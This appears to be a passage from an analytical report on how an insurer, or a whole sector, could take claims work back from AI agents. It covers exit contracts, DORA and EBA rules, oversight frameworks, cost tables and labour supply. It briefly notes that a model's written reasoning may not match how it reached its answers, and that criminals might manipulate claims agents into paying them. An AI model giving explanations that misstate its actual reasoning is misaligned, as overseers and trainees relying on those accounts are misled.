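No experiment has tested whether a whole team can take its work back after leaving it to AI for years. *When AI performs, what remains?* observes that most of the evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations. A proper test would need many similar teams, some of which handed their work to AI for several years while the others kept doing it, and few employers would agree to that.

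A team's output can't be predicted by adding up results for individuals. If every former claims handler kept 76% of their old speed, the team could manage much less than 76% of its old output if nobody remembered who approved large payments or which cases to send to the fraud investigators. It could also manage more than 76% if one handler with a good memory taught the rest.

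## Contracts, rules and practice that keep return possible

An organisation can do most to keep a return possible before it hands the work over, while its experienced staff are still there and the vendor still wants the contract. There is little evidence on which measures work. Of the 31 publications that von Bary and Westner reviewed, 19 discuss disappointed expectations as a reason to leave an outsourcing arrangement, but only two discuss building reversibility into one and only three discuss keeping technical ability in-house.

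Of the two papers on reversibility, the one by Al-Ahmad and Al-Oqaili draws on a single case, and the one by Veltri and colleagues uses press reports on 33. Veltri and colleagues argue that companies find it easier to take work back if their contract sets out the steps for leaving early and if they have made the supplier document its work in detail. This is plausible, but a company that insists on such terms may also be better managed or may already suspect that it will leave, so the terms may not be what made its return easier.

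### Terms to agree before signing

A termination clause sets out when the customer can leave and what it has to pay, and an assistance clause sets out what the vendor has to do during the move. The company that Butler and colleagues studied spent two months in negotiation because exit terms were missing, while NAV could reuse a procedure already in its contracts. An organisation can also bargain such rights away later, as HMRC did.

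Help from an AI vendor would differ from what those organisations needed. The vendor has no claims handlers who could explain their work, so it can help most by keeping the agents running while people take over. New handlers could then compare their decisions with the agents' and ask the agents questions. The insurer might ask for 12 months of this at the old price, paying only for the claims that agents still handle. It should also ask the vendor not to replace the underlying model during that time, because a replacement would suddenly change the behaviour trainees were learning from.

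Vendors can also end a contract. Von Bary and Westner cite research on suppliers that did so, for example because the client paid late or because they could not reuse what they had learned. An AI vendor might similarly withdraw a product that few customers use, so the insurer needs a long notice period that binds the vendor. No clause will keep the agents running if the vendor goes bankrupt or a government bans its product.

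### Records, instructions and manuals

The insurer should therefore keep its own copies of everything it would need, including the claims data, the prompts (the written instructions the agents follow), the logs of what the agents did, and settings such as the largest payment an agent can approve. It also needs the legal right to use them after the contract ends. The Post Office had to pay for such rights long after Horizon went live.

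After two years, the prompts may be the only up-to-date account of how the insurer handles claims. They would still make a poor manual for a trainee, because they can leave out insurance knowledge that is built into the model but that a trainee lacks.

Agent logs could supply thousands of worked examples, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer. A trainee who studies the agents' explanations might therefore learn a rule the agents never followed. NAV and AccComp had no prompts or agent logs to work from, so nobody yet knows how much these would help.

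The evidence is better for ordinary written procedures, which were enough for the simplest work that Ejodame and Oshri studied but not for work that relied on experience. Procedures that nobody uses also go out of date unnoticed. The insurer could check its manual twice a year by asking someone from another department to settle a few simple claims with it.

AccComp's missing tax allocations suggest that a list of everything the function does may be even more valuable than a manual. The insurer could draw up its list by watching handlers for a few weeks before they leave, since people often forget to mention steps they take without thinking. It would then have to add any new steps the agents take on.

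### Staff who still do the work

The three papers on in-house ability mostly offer arguments. Nagpal predicts that companies can take work back more easily if their IT is modular and they can connect the modules themselves. Benaroch and colleagues (2012) recommend keeping qualified staff who can judge the supplier's quality and continue learning during the contract. Wong advises companies to consider whether they can run the work before they take it back.

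The cases support this advice more strongly than the papers do. Retained experts helped ITServCorp and NAV. But AccComp kept its whole team and still lost the skill, so an organisation has to make sure its retained staff regularly do the job themselves.

One way to keep the ability to take back a function is to have people handle a share of the cases. An insurer, for example, should choose many of these cases at random, so that its claims handlers keep seeing ordinary claims as well as exceptions. It is unclear how large the share has to be.

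A rehearsal would test several of these measures at once. For one week, the insurer could send a tenth of its new claims to people, who would handle them from the first phone call to payment without the AI agents' help. They might find that their logins had expired, that a screen they needed no longer existed, or that the manual described last year's policy. The insurer would also learn how many claims each person could close in a day, which it needs to estimate how many people to hire.

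A rehearsal by a few experienced people can't show whether the insurer could recruit and train another 30. Pilots have a mixed record in real returns. The drug company ran one before taking back its data centre, but so did the government agency whose return failed.

### Rules on leaving a supplier

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Its *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires these firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also be able to leave a provider without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the service their customers get.

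Article 28 does not mention AI, but DORA defines technology services broadly, as "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" on an ongoing basis, so claims agents that a vendor runs for an insurer would almost certainly count. If the insurer ran a freely available model on its own computers, it might have no supplier to leave and so no duty to plan an exit, even though it would have just as few people left to handle claims.

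The firm's plan has to allow it to move the service to another provider or bring it back in-house. The insurer could comply without having people do the work again, by planning to use another provider's agents or to run agents on its own servers. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business going. A supervisor might reasonably ask who would handle claims if no agents were available, but Article 28 does not require the insurer to have people who could do it.

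Under DORA, firms must be able to end a contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, if its security proves weak, if changes could affect how it performs, or if the arrangement prevents the supervisor from overseeing the firm properly. A price rise is not on the list, so an insurer worried that its vendor will triple the price has to negotiate that right for itself. This may be difficult because suppliers often sell standardised services and financial firms struggle to get terms that suit them, as the EU acknowledges in the act's introductory text. In the same text, the EU calls for mandatory transition periods during which the supplier continues to provide the service. An insurer could use such a period for parallel running.

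The European Banking Authority (EBA) has separate guidelines for banks and payment firms, which do not cover insurers. Its 2019 guidelines covered all outsourcing. On 18 September 2026 it published replacements for services other than technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). The new guidelines call for detailed exit plans for services that support a critical or important function. As of 1 October the EBA had not set a date for them to take effect. Firms will have two years to bring existing arrangements for such functions into line.

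AI agents make it harder to tell which of the two sets of rules applies. A bank that outsources its customer service to a call centre would normally follow the EBA's guidelines. If the call centre then replaces most of its staff with agents, the bank has to decide whether the service now contains enough technology to fall under DORA. Morrison Foerster notes that such mixed services are becoming more common. The new guidelines require banks to record technology subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical service. These records could alert a bank that agents had replaced the people it was counting on as a fallback.

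In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS2/21 sets expectations for banks and insurers. *Developing DORA-Compliant Exit Strategies for Banks*, published by the data security software vendor Kiteworks, describes them as comparable to DORA's. SS2/21 distinguishes planned exits from "stressed" ones, such as those after a supplier's insolvency. It lets the firm choose how to exit, so switching suppliers is enough there too.

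The EU's Data Act covers customers of cloud services in every industry, and a vendor's hosted agents would probably count as such a service. As passed in 2023, it lets customers move, with their data, to another provider or to their own equipment on no more than two months' notice, normally allows 30 days for the move, and bans switching charges from January 2027. Thirty days may be enough to move files, but NAV's suppliers needed two to six months to pass on their knowledge.

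It is hard to tell whether banks' and insurers' exit plans would work, because Article 28 requires firms to test them but not to publish the results. In their autumn 2026 risk update, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities named external dependencies and emerging technologies among the financial system's key vulnerabilities (European Banking Authority, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit*, 2026). This warning was about dependence, not exit plans, but it suggests that supervisors do not think the rules have solved the problem.

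### Proposals for AI agents

Some proposals for AI agents go further than these rules by requiring people to keep doing some of the work. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) describes a framework for teams that combine people and AI. Each team keeps a register of what it has delegated, how much freedom the AI has, why, and how well the AI has done. DORA also requires a register, but of contracts with technology suppliers. A supervisor could learn from the DORA register which company runs the insurer's agents, but not which steps of a claim the agents handle.

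HAIF has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person do the work | Everything, as part of doing it |
| 2 | Produces the work | Every item before it goes out |
| 3 | Produces the work | A sample afterwards, 20% at first |
| 4 | Works alone within set limits | The limits, exceptions and occasional audits |

In HAIF, a task's level depends on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how much harm an error could do, and how well the AI has done it before. Agents could eventually settle claims for cracked windscreens at level 4. Disputed injury claims are poorly defined and errors can do a lot of harm, so people would have to handle them without AI. An insurer that followed HAIF from the start would therefore always have kept some claims staff.

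Bara recommends at least three work cycles at autonomy level 1, five at level 2 and eight at level 3 before the AI moves up. With two-week cycles, agents would need at least 32 weeks to reach level 4. A critical error immediately returns the work to a lower level, and any team member can order this without formal approval.

The rule works only if the team has enough people. Suppose agents handle 1,000 claims a month at level 3, and people check 200 of them. If the claims move down to level 2, people must check all 1,000. A shortage of reviewers is one of Bara's reasons for moving work down, so a team that couldn't manage 200 checks would need to do five times as many. Its only real option would be to settle fewer claims until it had hired more people.

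HAIF also requires teams that delegate work at level 2 or above to do that work without AI from time to time. More advanced teams can plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers find. Both practices would show whether retained staff still had their skills. But Bara demonstrates the framework only on an invented software team of six, leaves field testing for later and describes the thresholds as estimates. Bara also expects that teams under pressure may drop the safeguards when they need them most.

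Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose tighter controls on tasks whose effects are hard to undo. When an agent fails at a reversible task, the system could automatically give it to another agent. When an agent fails at an irreversible and important task, the system should stop or call in a person. They also propose "liability firebreaks" for chains of agents that pass work along. These are points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or ask a person for renewed authority.

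These controls make errors less likely to spread, but they depend on a person who can still judge the case. The paper suggests that contracts could name a backup agent, but this would only help an organisation switch to another agent. Its proposal to give people some tasks that an agent would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills, is more relevant to taking a function back. The paper accepts that this would be slightly inefficient and, like HAIF, provides no evidence that its proposal works.

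### What it costs to keep six people in practice

The insurer can estimate when this inefficiency is worth paying for. Suppose it keeps six of its 40 handlers settling claims, in addition to the four people who supervise the agents. The old team cost $4 million a year, or $100,000 per person, so the six cost $600,000 a year. They handle 15% of the claims. If the vendor charges per claim, and would charge $1.5 million a year to handle every claim, the insurer saves $225,000 in fees and the six cost it a net $375,000. If the vendor charges a flat fee, the net cost is the full $600,000.

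In exchange, a return becomes cheaper. The figures here assume, as in the earlier example, that a return costs 2 million plus up to 4 million for relearning, in proportion to the knowledge lost. With only the four supervisors, about 6% of the team's knowledge remains after two years, so a return costs almost 5.8 million. The six keep their knowledge because they use it every day, as long as the insurer replaces those who leave.

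The measure breaks even when the yearly chance of a return equals the net yearly cost divided by the saving. The result depends mainly on how much of the old team's knowledge the six can keep and teach to others.

| Knowledge kept, including the supervisors' | Cost of return | Saving | Break-even chance per year, fee by the claim | Break-even chance per year, flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (the six know only their own share) | $5.2m | $0.6m | 63% | 100% |
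| 50% | $4.0m | $1.8m | 21% | 34% |
| 75% | $3.0m | $2.8m | 14% | 22% |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, because experienced handlers know many of the same things. If it is right and the vendor charges by the claim, the six are worth keeping when the chance of a return is at least 21% a year, or about 50% within three years. An insurer that puts the chance at only 5% a year would need the six to save it 7.5 million, more than the whole return would cost.

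The calculation leaves out several benefits of keeping the six. They could handle the most urgent claims if the agents suddenly became unavailable, and the insurer would lose fewer customers if it took the work back faster. They could also spot mistakes by the agents that nobody else at the insurer would recognise. If the vendor tripled its price to 4.5 million, it would charge 0.675 million for the claims the six handle, so keeping the six would cost less than giving their claims to the agents.

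A smaller group may be better value, since each additional handler adds less new knowledge. If three handlers preserved 40% of the knowledge instead of 50%, the break-even chance would fall from 21% to about 14% a year. But with three, one resignation removes a third of the people still in practice, and the insurer would have to train a replacement quickly. It could get more from a small group by assigning them mainly injury claims, which take longest to learn, and enough windscreen claims to stay familiar with simple ones.

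## An estimate for one organisation

The figure used so far for the insurer's cost of taking the work back, between 3 and 6 million dollars, was invented. Estimating the cost step by step requires deciding which lessons from outsourcing apply to AI agents, because there is no other evidence for some of the steps.

### How agents differ from a supplier

Unlike an outsourcing supplier, an AI vendor has no claims handlers who could move to the insurer, so the insurer has to find and train almost everyone it needs. This difference adds more to the cost than any other.

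Apart from the growth in claims, the agents may also be doing more than people ever did because they can answer at any hour. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week (168 ÷ 40). The insurer could close the desk at night, but it would then be ending part of the service rather than taking it back.

Suppliers also change the work. One bank process that Ejodame and Oshri studied ran on paper when the bank outsourced it, and the supplier had automated it by the time the bank took it back 11 years later. The bank had few systems or people of its own left for the job, but it learned the new process easily because the process followed fixed rules and the supplier's software broke it into steps that a clerk could follow on a screen. An AI agent may instead read a whole claim file at once and produce a decision, leaving no sequence of steps for a person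 to take over.

The price of AI can also fall far below the cost of an in-house team, whereas a supplier's price usually stays closer to it because most of the supplier's costs are wages. If the insurer's agents went from $1.5 million a year to $0.5 million, a $4 million team would cost $3.5 million a year more than the agents instead of $2.5 million more. The return itself would cost no more than before, but the insurer would need a stronger reason for it, such as a regulator's order or a risk it can't accept.

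In other ways, agents make it easier to take a function back. A supplier's staff may leave before a contract ends, but agents can keep working at the same standard until the last day, as long as the vendor keeps the model available.

Agents can also turn their logs into draft procedures and practice cases. Deloitte interviewed 17 chief claims officers at American insurers and describes companies that already train adjusters with simulated conversations and AI role-play, but it reports only "early indicators" that these methods help. Written procedures have limits even when an agent drafts them well. A manager at the bank told Ejodame and Oshri that work "doesn't always play out the way you map it", and that the bank always underestimated how complex its processes were.

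Contracts with AI vendors can be much shorter than the five to 12 years common in the older outsourcing deals. An insurer that pays by the year can let the contract run out while it trains its staff, and may owe nothing for leaving. But a vendor with a one-year contract can raise its price or withdraw the product sooner.

Outsourcing is therefore a reasonable guide to negotiating an exit and transferring knowledge, but a poor guide to recruitment and training. Figures from employers of claims staff are more useful for those.

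### What remains when the agents are gone

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of debris that an AI system leaves behind when an organisation stops using it: lost trust, unassigned responsibility, lost capability, distorted data, altered procedures and unrepaired harm to particular people. For each kind, the paper gives a question that an auditor could answer from evidence.

An organisation has capability debris if its staff could not do the original task competently today without the system, and procedural debris if its workflow still assumes that the system's outputs exist. An insurer can have either problem without the other. It might bring back its old manual but have nobody able to apply it, or it might hire excellent handlers whose injury claims wait in a queue for a fraud score that no agent produces any more. Training deals with the first problem, but the second requires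 redesigning the work.

Data debris would make both harder to fix. If the agents misjudged the severity of injuries for two years, their wrong labels will still be in the claims records, and new handlers who look up similar cases will copy the mistakes.

Frimpong gives no costs or durations, and the paper's evidence is thin. Its section on capability cites the Finnish accounting firm, so it adds no new case of lost skill. One of the paper's two examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon dropped because it was biased against women, but Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has published an account of how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards.

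In the other, better documented example, Dutch tax officials used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits, and a parliamentary inquiry found that they had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, after officials had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. An insurer whose AI agents had wrongly refused claims might similarly have to reopen them, and it would need its few experienced staff for this while they were also needed to train others. The estimate below does not include this work.

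Frimpong also proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. Two items would directly help an insurer that wants to do the work itself: saving the system's decisions and logs before switching it off, and comparing the procedures used before and after adopting the system. But Frimpong doubts that many organisations would follow the whole checklist voluntarily, because it requires them to document their own failures.

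### Finding and training claims handlers

Filling one post is fairly quick. In the United States, the median time from opening a vacancy to an accepted offer is about a month and a half, according to SHRM (2025), an association of human resources professionals. The new employee then has to work out a notice period. Organisations can also hire many people at once. The US Department of Veterans Affairs hired 3,279 people to process benefit claims in one year, above its target of 2,520. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Hiring of Claims Processors Generally Met Requirements* (2025) estimates that hiring took 59 days on average. However, the department had special permission to skip some of the usual steps, and the auditors did not review the stages before each job notice closed.

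Other public employers are much slower. New Jersey's state office for deciding federal disability claims typically takes nine months to hire someone, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025).

An insurer would face some competition for staff. The Jacobson Group's *Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2026) lists claims among the three types of role most in demand. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* projects 21,600 openings a year in these occupations, so one insurer looking for about 40 people would hardly affect the market. Many insurers taking claims work back from AI agents at the same time would have a larger effect.

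Recruiting people is also cheaper than onboarding them. SHRM (2025) puts the average cost of hiring someone below executive level at $5,475. The claims officers Deloitte interviewed said onboarding a new adjuster costs $8,000 to $10,000 in the first year. Most of that goes on teaching insurance basics, processes, compliance and systems, and the figure appears to exclude the adjuster's pay.

Pay is the larger cost, because a trainee earns a salary long before working at full speed. New disability examiners typically train for a year, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that they generally need about two years before their office sees a benefit in completed cases. Two years is probably near the upper end for the insurer, because disability examiners sometimes read thousands of pages of medical records for one claimant, while many motor claims involve a photograph and a repair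 bill. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says people who appraise car damage may train for several months.

Training many people at once also takes experienced staff away from their usual work. There were about as many disability examiners in 2021 as in 2018, but they made 20% fewer decisions. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025) attributes the fall to experienced examiners who had stopped handling cases to teach. The pandemic also disrupted the work in 2021, so teaching may not explain the whole fall. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2021) reports that the veterans' department hired so many people at once that it struggled to provide enough instructors. The insurer's agents could keep processing claims during the training, but the insurer would still need people to teach.

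Some trainees will leave before they are useful. Attrition averaged 19% a year among disability examiners and about 20% at the insurers in Deloitte's interviews, but about 6% among the veterans' claims processors. Even among those processors, half of those who resigned in 2023 had been in the job for 10 to 12 months or less, about the time the auditors would expect them to take to become proficient.

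### The inputs

The estimate uses the following inputs. "Borrowed" means that a figure comes from outsourcing.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits per handler | $100,000 a year | Assumed; the median wage at insurers is $78,380 |
| Cost per hire | $5,475 | Measured across US employers |
| Time to recruit a team | 2–9 months | Measured for single posts and public bodies; assumed for this team |
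| Onboarding per hire | $8,000–$10,000 | Measured, but only through interviews |
| Time for a new handler to reach full speed | 6–24 months | Upper end measured for disability claims; lower end assumed |
| Time for a returning handler to reach full speed | 1–3 months after six months away | Assumed |
| New staff who leave during the return | 6–20% | Measured as yearly attrition |
| Trainers | One for every five trainees, at $150,000 a year | Assumed |
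| Decision and negotiation | 1–6 months | Two months borrowed; the rest assumed |
| Parallel running | 1–9 months | Two to six months borrowed; the rest assumed |
| Agents' fee | $1.5 million a year | Assumed |
| Software and access for people | $50,000–$1.5 million | Assumed |

Two figures in this estimate come from other cases. One company needed two months to negotiate an exit that its contract had not provided for, and NAV's suppliers took two to six months to pass on their knowledge.

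Learners are assumed to work at half speed on average until they reach full speed. A new handler who takes 12 months to learn therefore costs the insurer half a year's pay, or $50,000, for work not done. Meanwhile, the agents settle the remaining claims. Their fee for those claims isn't a cost of the return, because the insurer would have paid it anyway. Agent fees count only during parallel running, when agents and people handle the same claims. Trainers stay for half of the learning period, in line with the disability examiners, whose two-year learning period includes one year of training.

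### Three situations

Six months after handover, the 40 handlers have moved to other jobs in the company and the old process is intact. At best, 37 come back and the insurer hires three people. At worst, ten have left or don't want to return.

**Two years after handover**, only four handlers remain, supervising the agents, but the procedures are up to date. The insurer needs 36 new people. Allowing for those who leave, it has to hire 39 (36 ÷ 0.94) to 45 (36 ÷ 0.80).

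**Five years after handover**, the insurer has redesigned the process around the agents, and only two of the four supervisors are left. If the workload is unchanged, the insurer needs a team of 40, so it has to add 38 people, which takes 41 hires. If claims have grown by 35%, it needs a team of 54, so it has to add 52 people, which takes 65 hires.

The table gives the length of each step and its cost in thousands of dollars.

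| Step | Six months after | Two years after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1–2 months; 50–100 | 2–4 months; 100–200 | 3–6 months; 200–400 |
| Recovery of procedures | 2–4 weeks; 67–133 | 2–3 months; 267–600 | 6–12 months; 900–2,300 |
| Recruitment | 2–3 months; 16–55 | 2–6 months; 214–246 | 3–9 months; 224–356 |
| Training | 1–3 months; 253–1,475 | 6–24 months; 1,587–6,300 | 12–24 months; 3,053–9,100 |
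| Parallel running | 1–2 months; 125–250 | 2–6 months; 250–750 | 3–9 months; 375–1,125 |
| Cutover | 1–3 months; 33–100 | 3–6 months; 100–400 | 3–6 months; 100–540 |
| **Total cost** | **544–2,113** | **2,518–8,496** | **4,852–13,821** |
| **Total time** | **4–9 months** | **13–40 months** | **24–48 months** |

The costs come from these calculations:

- **Decision:** The sums for management time and legal advice are assumptions.
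- **Recovery of procedures:** In the first two situations, four experienced people check the procedures. In the third, eight people rebuild them over six to 12 months, which costs $400,000 to $800,000 in pay. The rest is for software.
- **Recruitment:** This is the number of hires multiplied by $5,475.
- **Training, six months after:** At best, 37 returning handlers each lose half a month of work ($154,000 in total) and three new ones cost $33,000 each. At worst, 30 returning handlers each lose a month and a half ($375,000) and ten new ones cost $110,000 each.
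- **Training, two years after:** At best, 39 people cost $33,000 each and eight trainers stay for three months. At worst, 45 people cost $110,000 each and nine trainers stay for a year.
- **Training, five years after:** At best, 41 people cost $58,000 each and nine trainers stay for six months. At worst, 65 people cost $110,000 each and 13 trainers stay for a year.
- **Parallel running:** The agents' fee is $125,000 a month.
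- **Cutover:** The team works overtime to keep up, at an extra 10 to 20% of its pay.

The total times are shorter than the sum of the steps because some steps overlap. Parallel running happens during the last part of training, and the insurer can recover its procedures and recruit at the same time. After two years, for example, the longest route takes 4 months for the decision, 6 for recruitment, 24 for training and 6 for cutover, or 40 in all. Cutover ends only when the team has met the old standard without the agents for some months. In the first situation, the few newcomers continue learning after cutover.

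Some of the waiting depends on other departments. At the drug company that Ejodame and Oshri studied, the project started slowly because it was hard to get time from the business units. The project's managers then told everyone who was causing a delay how many euros a year it cost.

The extremes of each range are unlikely because they require every input to be at its best or worst at the same time. A middle case for the second situation assumes 42 hires who need a year to reach full speed, four months of parallel running, and the midpoints of the other ranges. It costs about $4.7 million and takes about two years. If the insurer wants to recover that money within three years, the agents have to cost about $1.6 million a year more than people.

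### Which inputs matter most

Training accounts for two-thirds of the cost in this middle case. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others constant.

| Change | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Middle case, two years after handover | $4.7m |
| New handlers need 6 or 24 months instead of 12 | $3.3m or $7.5m |
| Claims have grown by 35%, so the team needs 54 people | $6.0m |
| Half of the hires are former handlers who relearn in five months | $4.1m |
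| The agents' price has tripled before parallel running | $5.7m |
| Attrition is 6% or 20% | $4.4m or $4.9m |
| Parallel running lasts two or six months | $4.5m or $5.0m |
| Each hire costs twice as much | $4.9m |

The time people need to become competent matters most, followed by the number of new people the insurer has to train, and then the agents' price at the time of the return. If the insurer is leaving because of a price rise, it could save money by having the agents check a sample of the claims instead of all of them.

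The cost of a hire is the best-measured input, but it makes little difference to the estimate. The estimate depends most on how long trainees need to learn the work, and the only figures for that come from a harder kind of claims work in the public sector. An insurer could improve the estimate considerably by looking up how long its own trainees needed in the years before the handover, which its personnel and claims records should show.

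If the insurer had signed a long contract, it might also have to pay to end it early. The British government paid almost half a year's fees when it ended its probation contracts early, and the equivalent for this insurer would be around $0.7 million.

Mistakes by the new team could cost more than everything in the table. Insurers that relied more heavily on underprepared staff told Deloitte that they paid out up to 20% more on claims. Deloitte did not publish the underlying data, and it has a reason to stress the problem because it advises insurers on training. But if the insurer settles 1,000 claims a month at an average of $5,000, or $60 million a year, even an 8% overpayment for one year would cost $4.8 million, as much as the whole return in the middle case. Four months of parallel running would cost $0.5 million. The insurer would recover that if comparing the team's results with the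 agents' prevented overpayments equal to less than 1% of a year's claims.

### Comparison with recorded returns

In the British contracts where work was brought back in-house, or was due to be, the one-off costs equalled about 0.3 to 1.3 years of payments to the supplier. Dividing the insurer's costs by the agents' fee would give much higher ratios, but mainly because agents are cheap. It is fairer to divide them by the $4 million a year that the old team cost.

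| Situation | Cost of return ÷ yearly cost of the old team |
|---|---|
| Six months after handover | 0.14–0.53 |
| Two years after handover | 0.6–2.1 |
| Five years after handover | 1.2–3.5 |

The estimate for the second situation overlaps with the British range but extends well above it, partly because staff moved with the work in several of the British cases. Without recruitment and training, the insurer's return after two years would cost 0.2 to 0.5 times the old team's yearly pay, towards the low end of the British range. This suggests that most of the extra cost of taking work back from agents comes from having no staff ready to take over. The British figures leave out some costs, so the true difference may be smaller.

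The insurer's 13 to 40 months look plausible compared with NAV's six months to more than two years for each area and the probation service's 35 months, though only the insurer's range includes the first months of working alone.

The estimate for the first situation is 0.14 to 0.53 years' pay. This is close to what the Careerminds survey implies for employers that rehired after six months and broke even, which is half a year's pay or less. Those employers could often call back people who had only just left, so the survey is weak evidence about the other two situations, in which the cost is several times higher.

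An organisation that keeps its old staff on the payroll stays in the first situation only for a time. The Finnish accounting firm had kept its team and still needed about two years to show a clear recovery. If the insurer's former handlers never settle a claim in their new jobs, the estimate of one to three months for relearning will become less realistic every year.

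## When many organisations have to go back at once

The estimate for one insurer assumed that other insurers still employ and train claims handlers. If the others have also handed their claims to agents, and something forces all the insurers to take the work back in the same year, they will compete for the few people who still know how to do it.

Several events could force many organisations to take functions back from AI agents at once. The company behind a widely used model could go bankrupt, or criminals could find a way to make claims agents pay them. A court could rule that a person has to decide every injury claim, or a government could order firms to stop using agents. A court or government can set a deadline some way ahead, but a bankruptcy or a security failure may give organisations only days.

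### How many people a sector would need

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 389,700 claims jobs in the United States in 2025. It expects 21,600 openings a year, all to replace people leaving the occupation, so this figure is a fair measure of how many newcomers the occupation takes in during a normal year.

Suppose employers hand some of these jobs to agents and keep one person in ten, as the insurer did. Suppose they all later want people back within a year. The table compares the number of people they would need with normal recruitment.

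| Share of claims jobs handed over, then taken back | People needed | Yearly openings in the remaining jobs | Years of normal recruitment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 | 21,400 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 35,100 | 19,400 | 1.8 |
| 25% | 87,700 | 16,200 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 175,400 | 10,800 | 16 |

In the 10% row, employers would need about 35,100 people (389,700 × 0.1 × 0.9) to take the work back. The other 90% of jobs produce about 19,400 openings a year (21,600 × 0.9). As employers hand over more jobs, they need more people to reverse the change, while the occupation trains fewer. Raising the share handed over from 10% to 50%, a fivefold increase, therefore multiplies the years of recruitment needed by nine.

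Employers could recruit faster by paying more, and most claims jobs require only a high school diploma, so plenty of people could learn the work. But beginners start on small claims under experienced colleagues, who would be scarce. With one trainer for every five trainees, an insurer that needs 36 new people needs about seven trainers and has four supervisors. It can hire the other three from competitors if it is the only insurer taking work back, but if every insurer tries this, higher pay mostly moves the same experts between companies.

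Suppose a group of insurers has ten experienced people left for every 100 posts. If five teach and the other five handle claims, the teachers can train 25 people a year, and filling the 90 vacancies takes almost four years. If trainees can teach as soon as they finish a year's training, it takes about two. Both figures ignore trainees who drop out.

Former handlers would help a lot. Each insurer that hands the work to AI agents lets some handlers go, so their number grows with the number of insurers that would need them. If the sector had to take the work back within months, it could probably rehire many of its old staff, but after five years most would have other careers or be out of practice.

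Customer service would be easier to restaff than claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projected 373,400 openings a year between 2022 and 2032, about 17 times as many as in claims. Customer service is a much larger occupation, and people learn it on the job.

### Replacing most of an occupation

The United States has had to rebuild a skilled workforce at short notice before. About 11,400 of its 17,272 air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August 1981, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan fired more than 10,000 of them, which left fewer than 4,700 controllers, according to the Department of Transportation.

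The system kept working, but at 75 to 83% of its pre-strike scheduled airline traffic. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986) found little chance that the aviation authority would reach its staffing goals for that year or the next. The authority was fully staffed again only by 1992, about 11 years after the strike. Almost 28,000 people had entered its screening programme and 57% had succeeded, so it needed about 175 candidates for every 100 who passed.

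Insurers should recover faster than this, because claims handling is easier to learn and they could rehire former staff, whereas in 1986 Congress was still considering whether to let the authority rehire some of the controllers it had fired. But the controllers who stayed had been directing aircraft every day, while an insurer's supervisors might not have settled an ordinary claim for years.

### Fewer beginners

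The number of people learning some kinds of office work may already be falling. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

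Employers mainly hired fewer young people, rather than losing or dismissing more of them. Experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI showed no comparable gap, so the people who could train others are still at work, but fewer beginners are learning from them. The decline was steepest in occupations where people use AI to carry out tasks, which is closer to a handover than using it for advice.

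It is less clear that AI caused the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to nine. In a national survey, the gap was about two points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether young workers' employment in the same jobs had fallen like this before. Official employment records show that by the end of 2025 it had fallen about 16% in exposed industries, relative to older workers and other industries. It also fell about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, long before ChatGPT. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but this time their employment has held up.

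*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the industries most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline to monetary policy. Hiring fell immediately after the release, when employers had barely tried the product, which raises doubt about whether AI caused the drop. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points to a slowdown in hiring across the economy, which hurts young people in every industry.

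*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* links Danish surveys of AI use to official records. It rules out overall effects of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, even though most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots. However, the study covers chatbots that help employees, which are very different from agents that replace teams.

An insurer that needs claims handlers in 2030 faces the same shortage whether AI or interest rates caused too few people to learn the work in 2025. The cause matters more for whether hiring will recover, because interest rates can fall again, but employers are unlikely to resume training beginners for work they expect agents to do.

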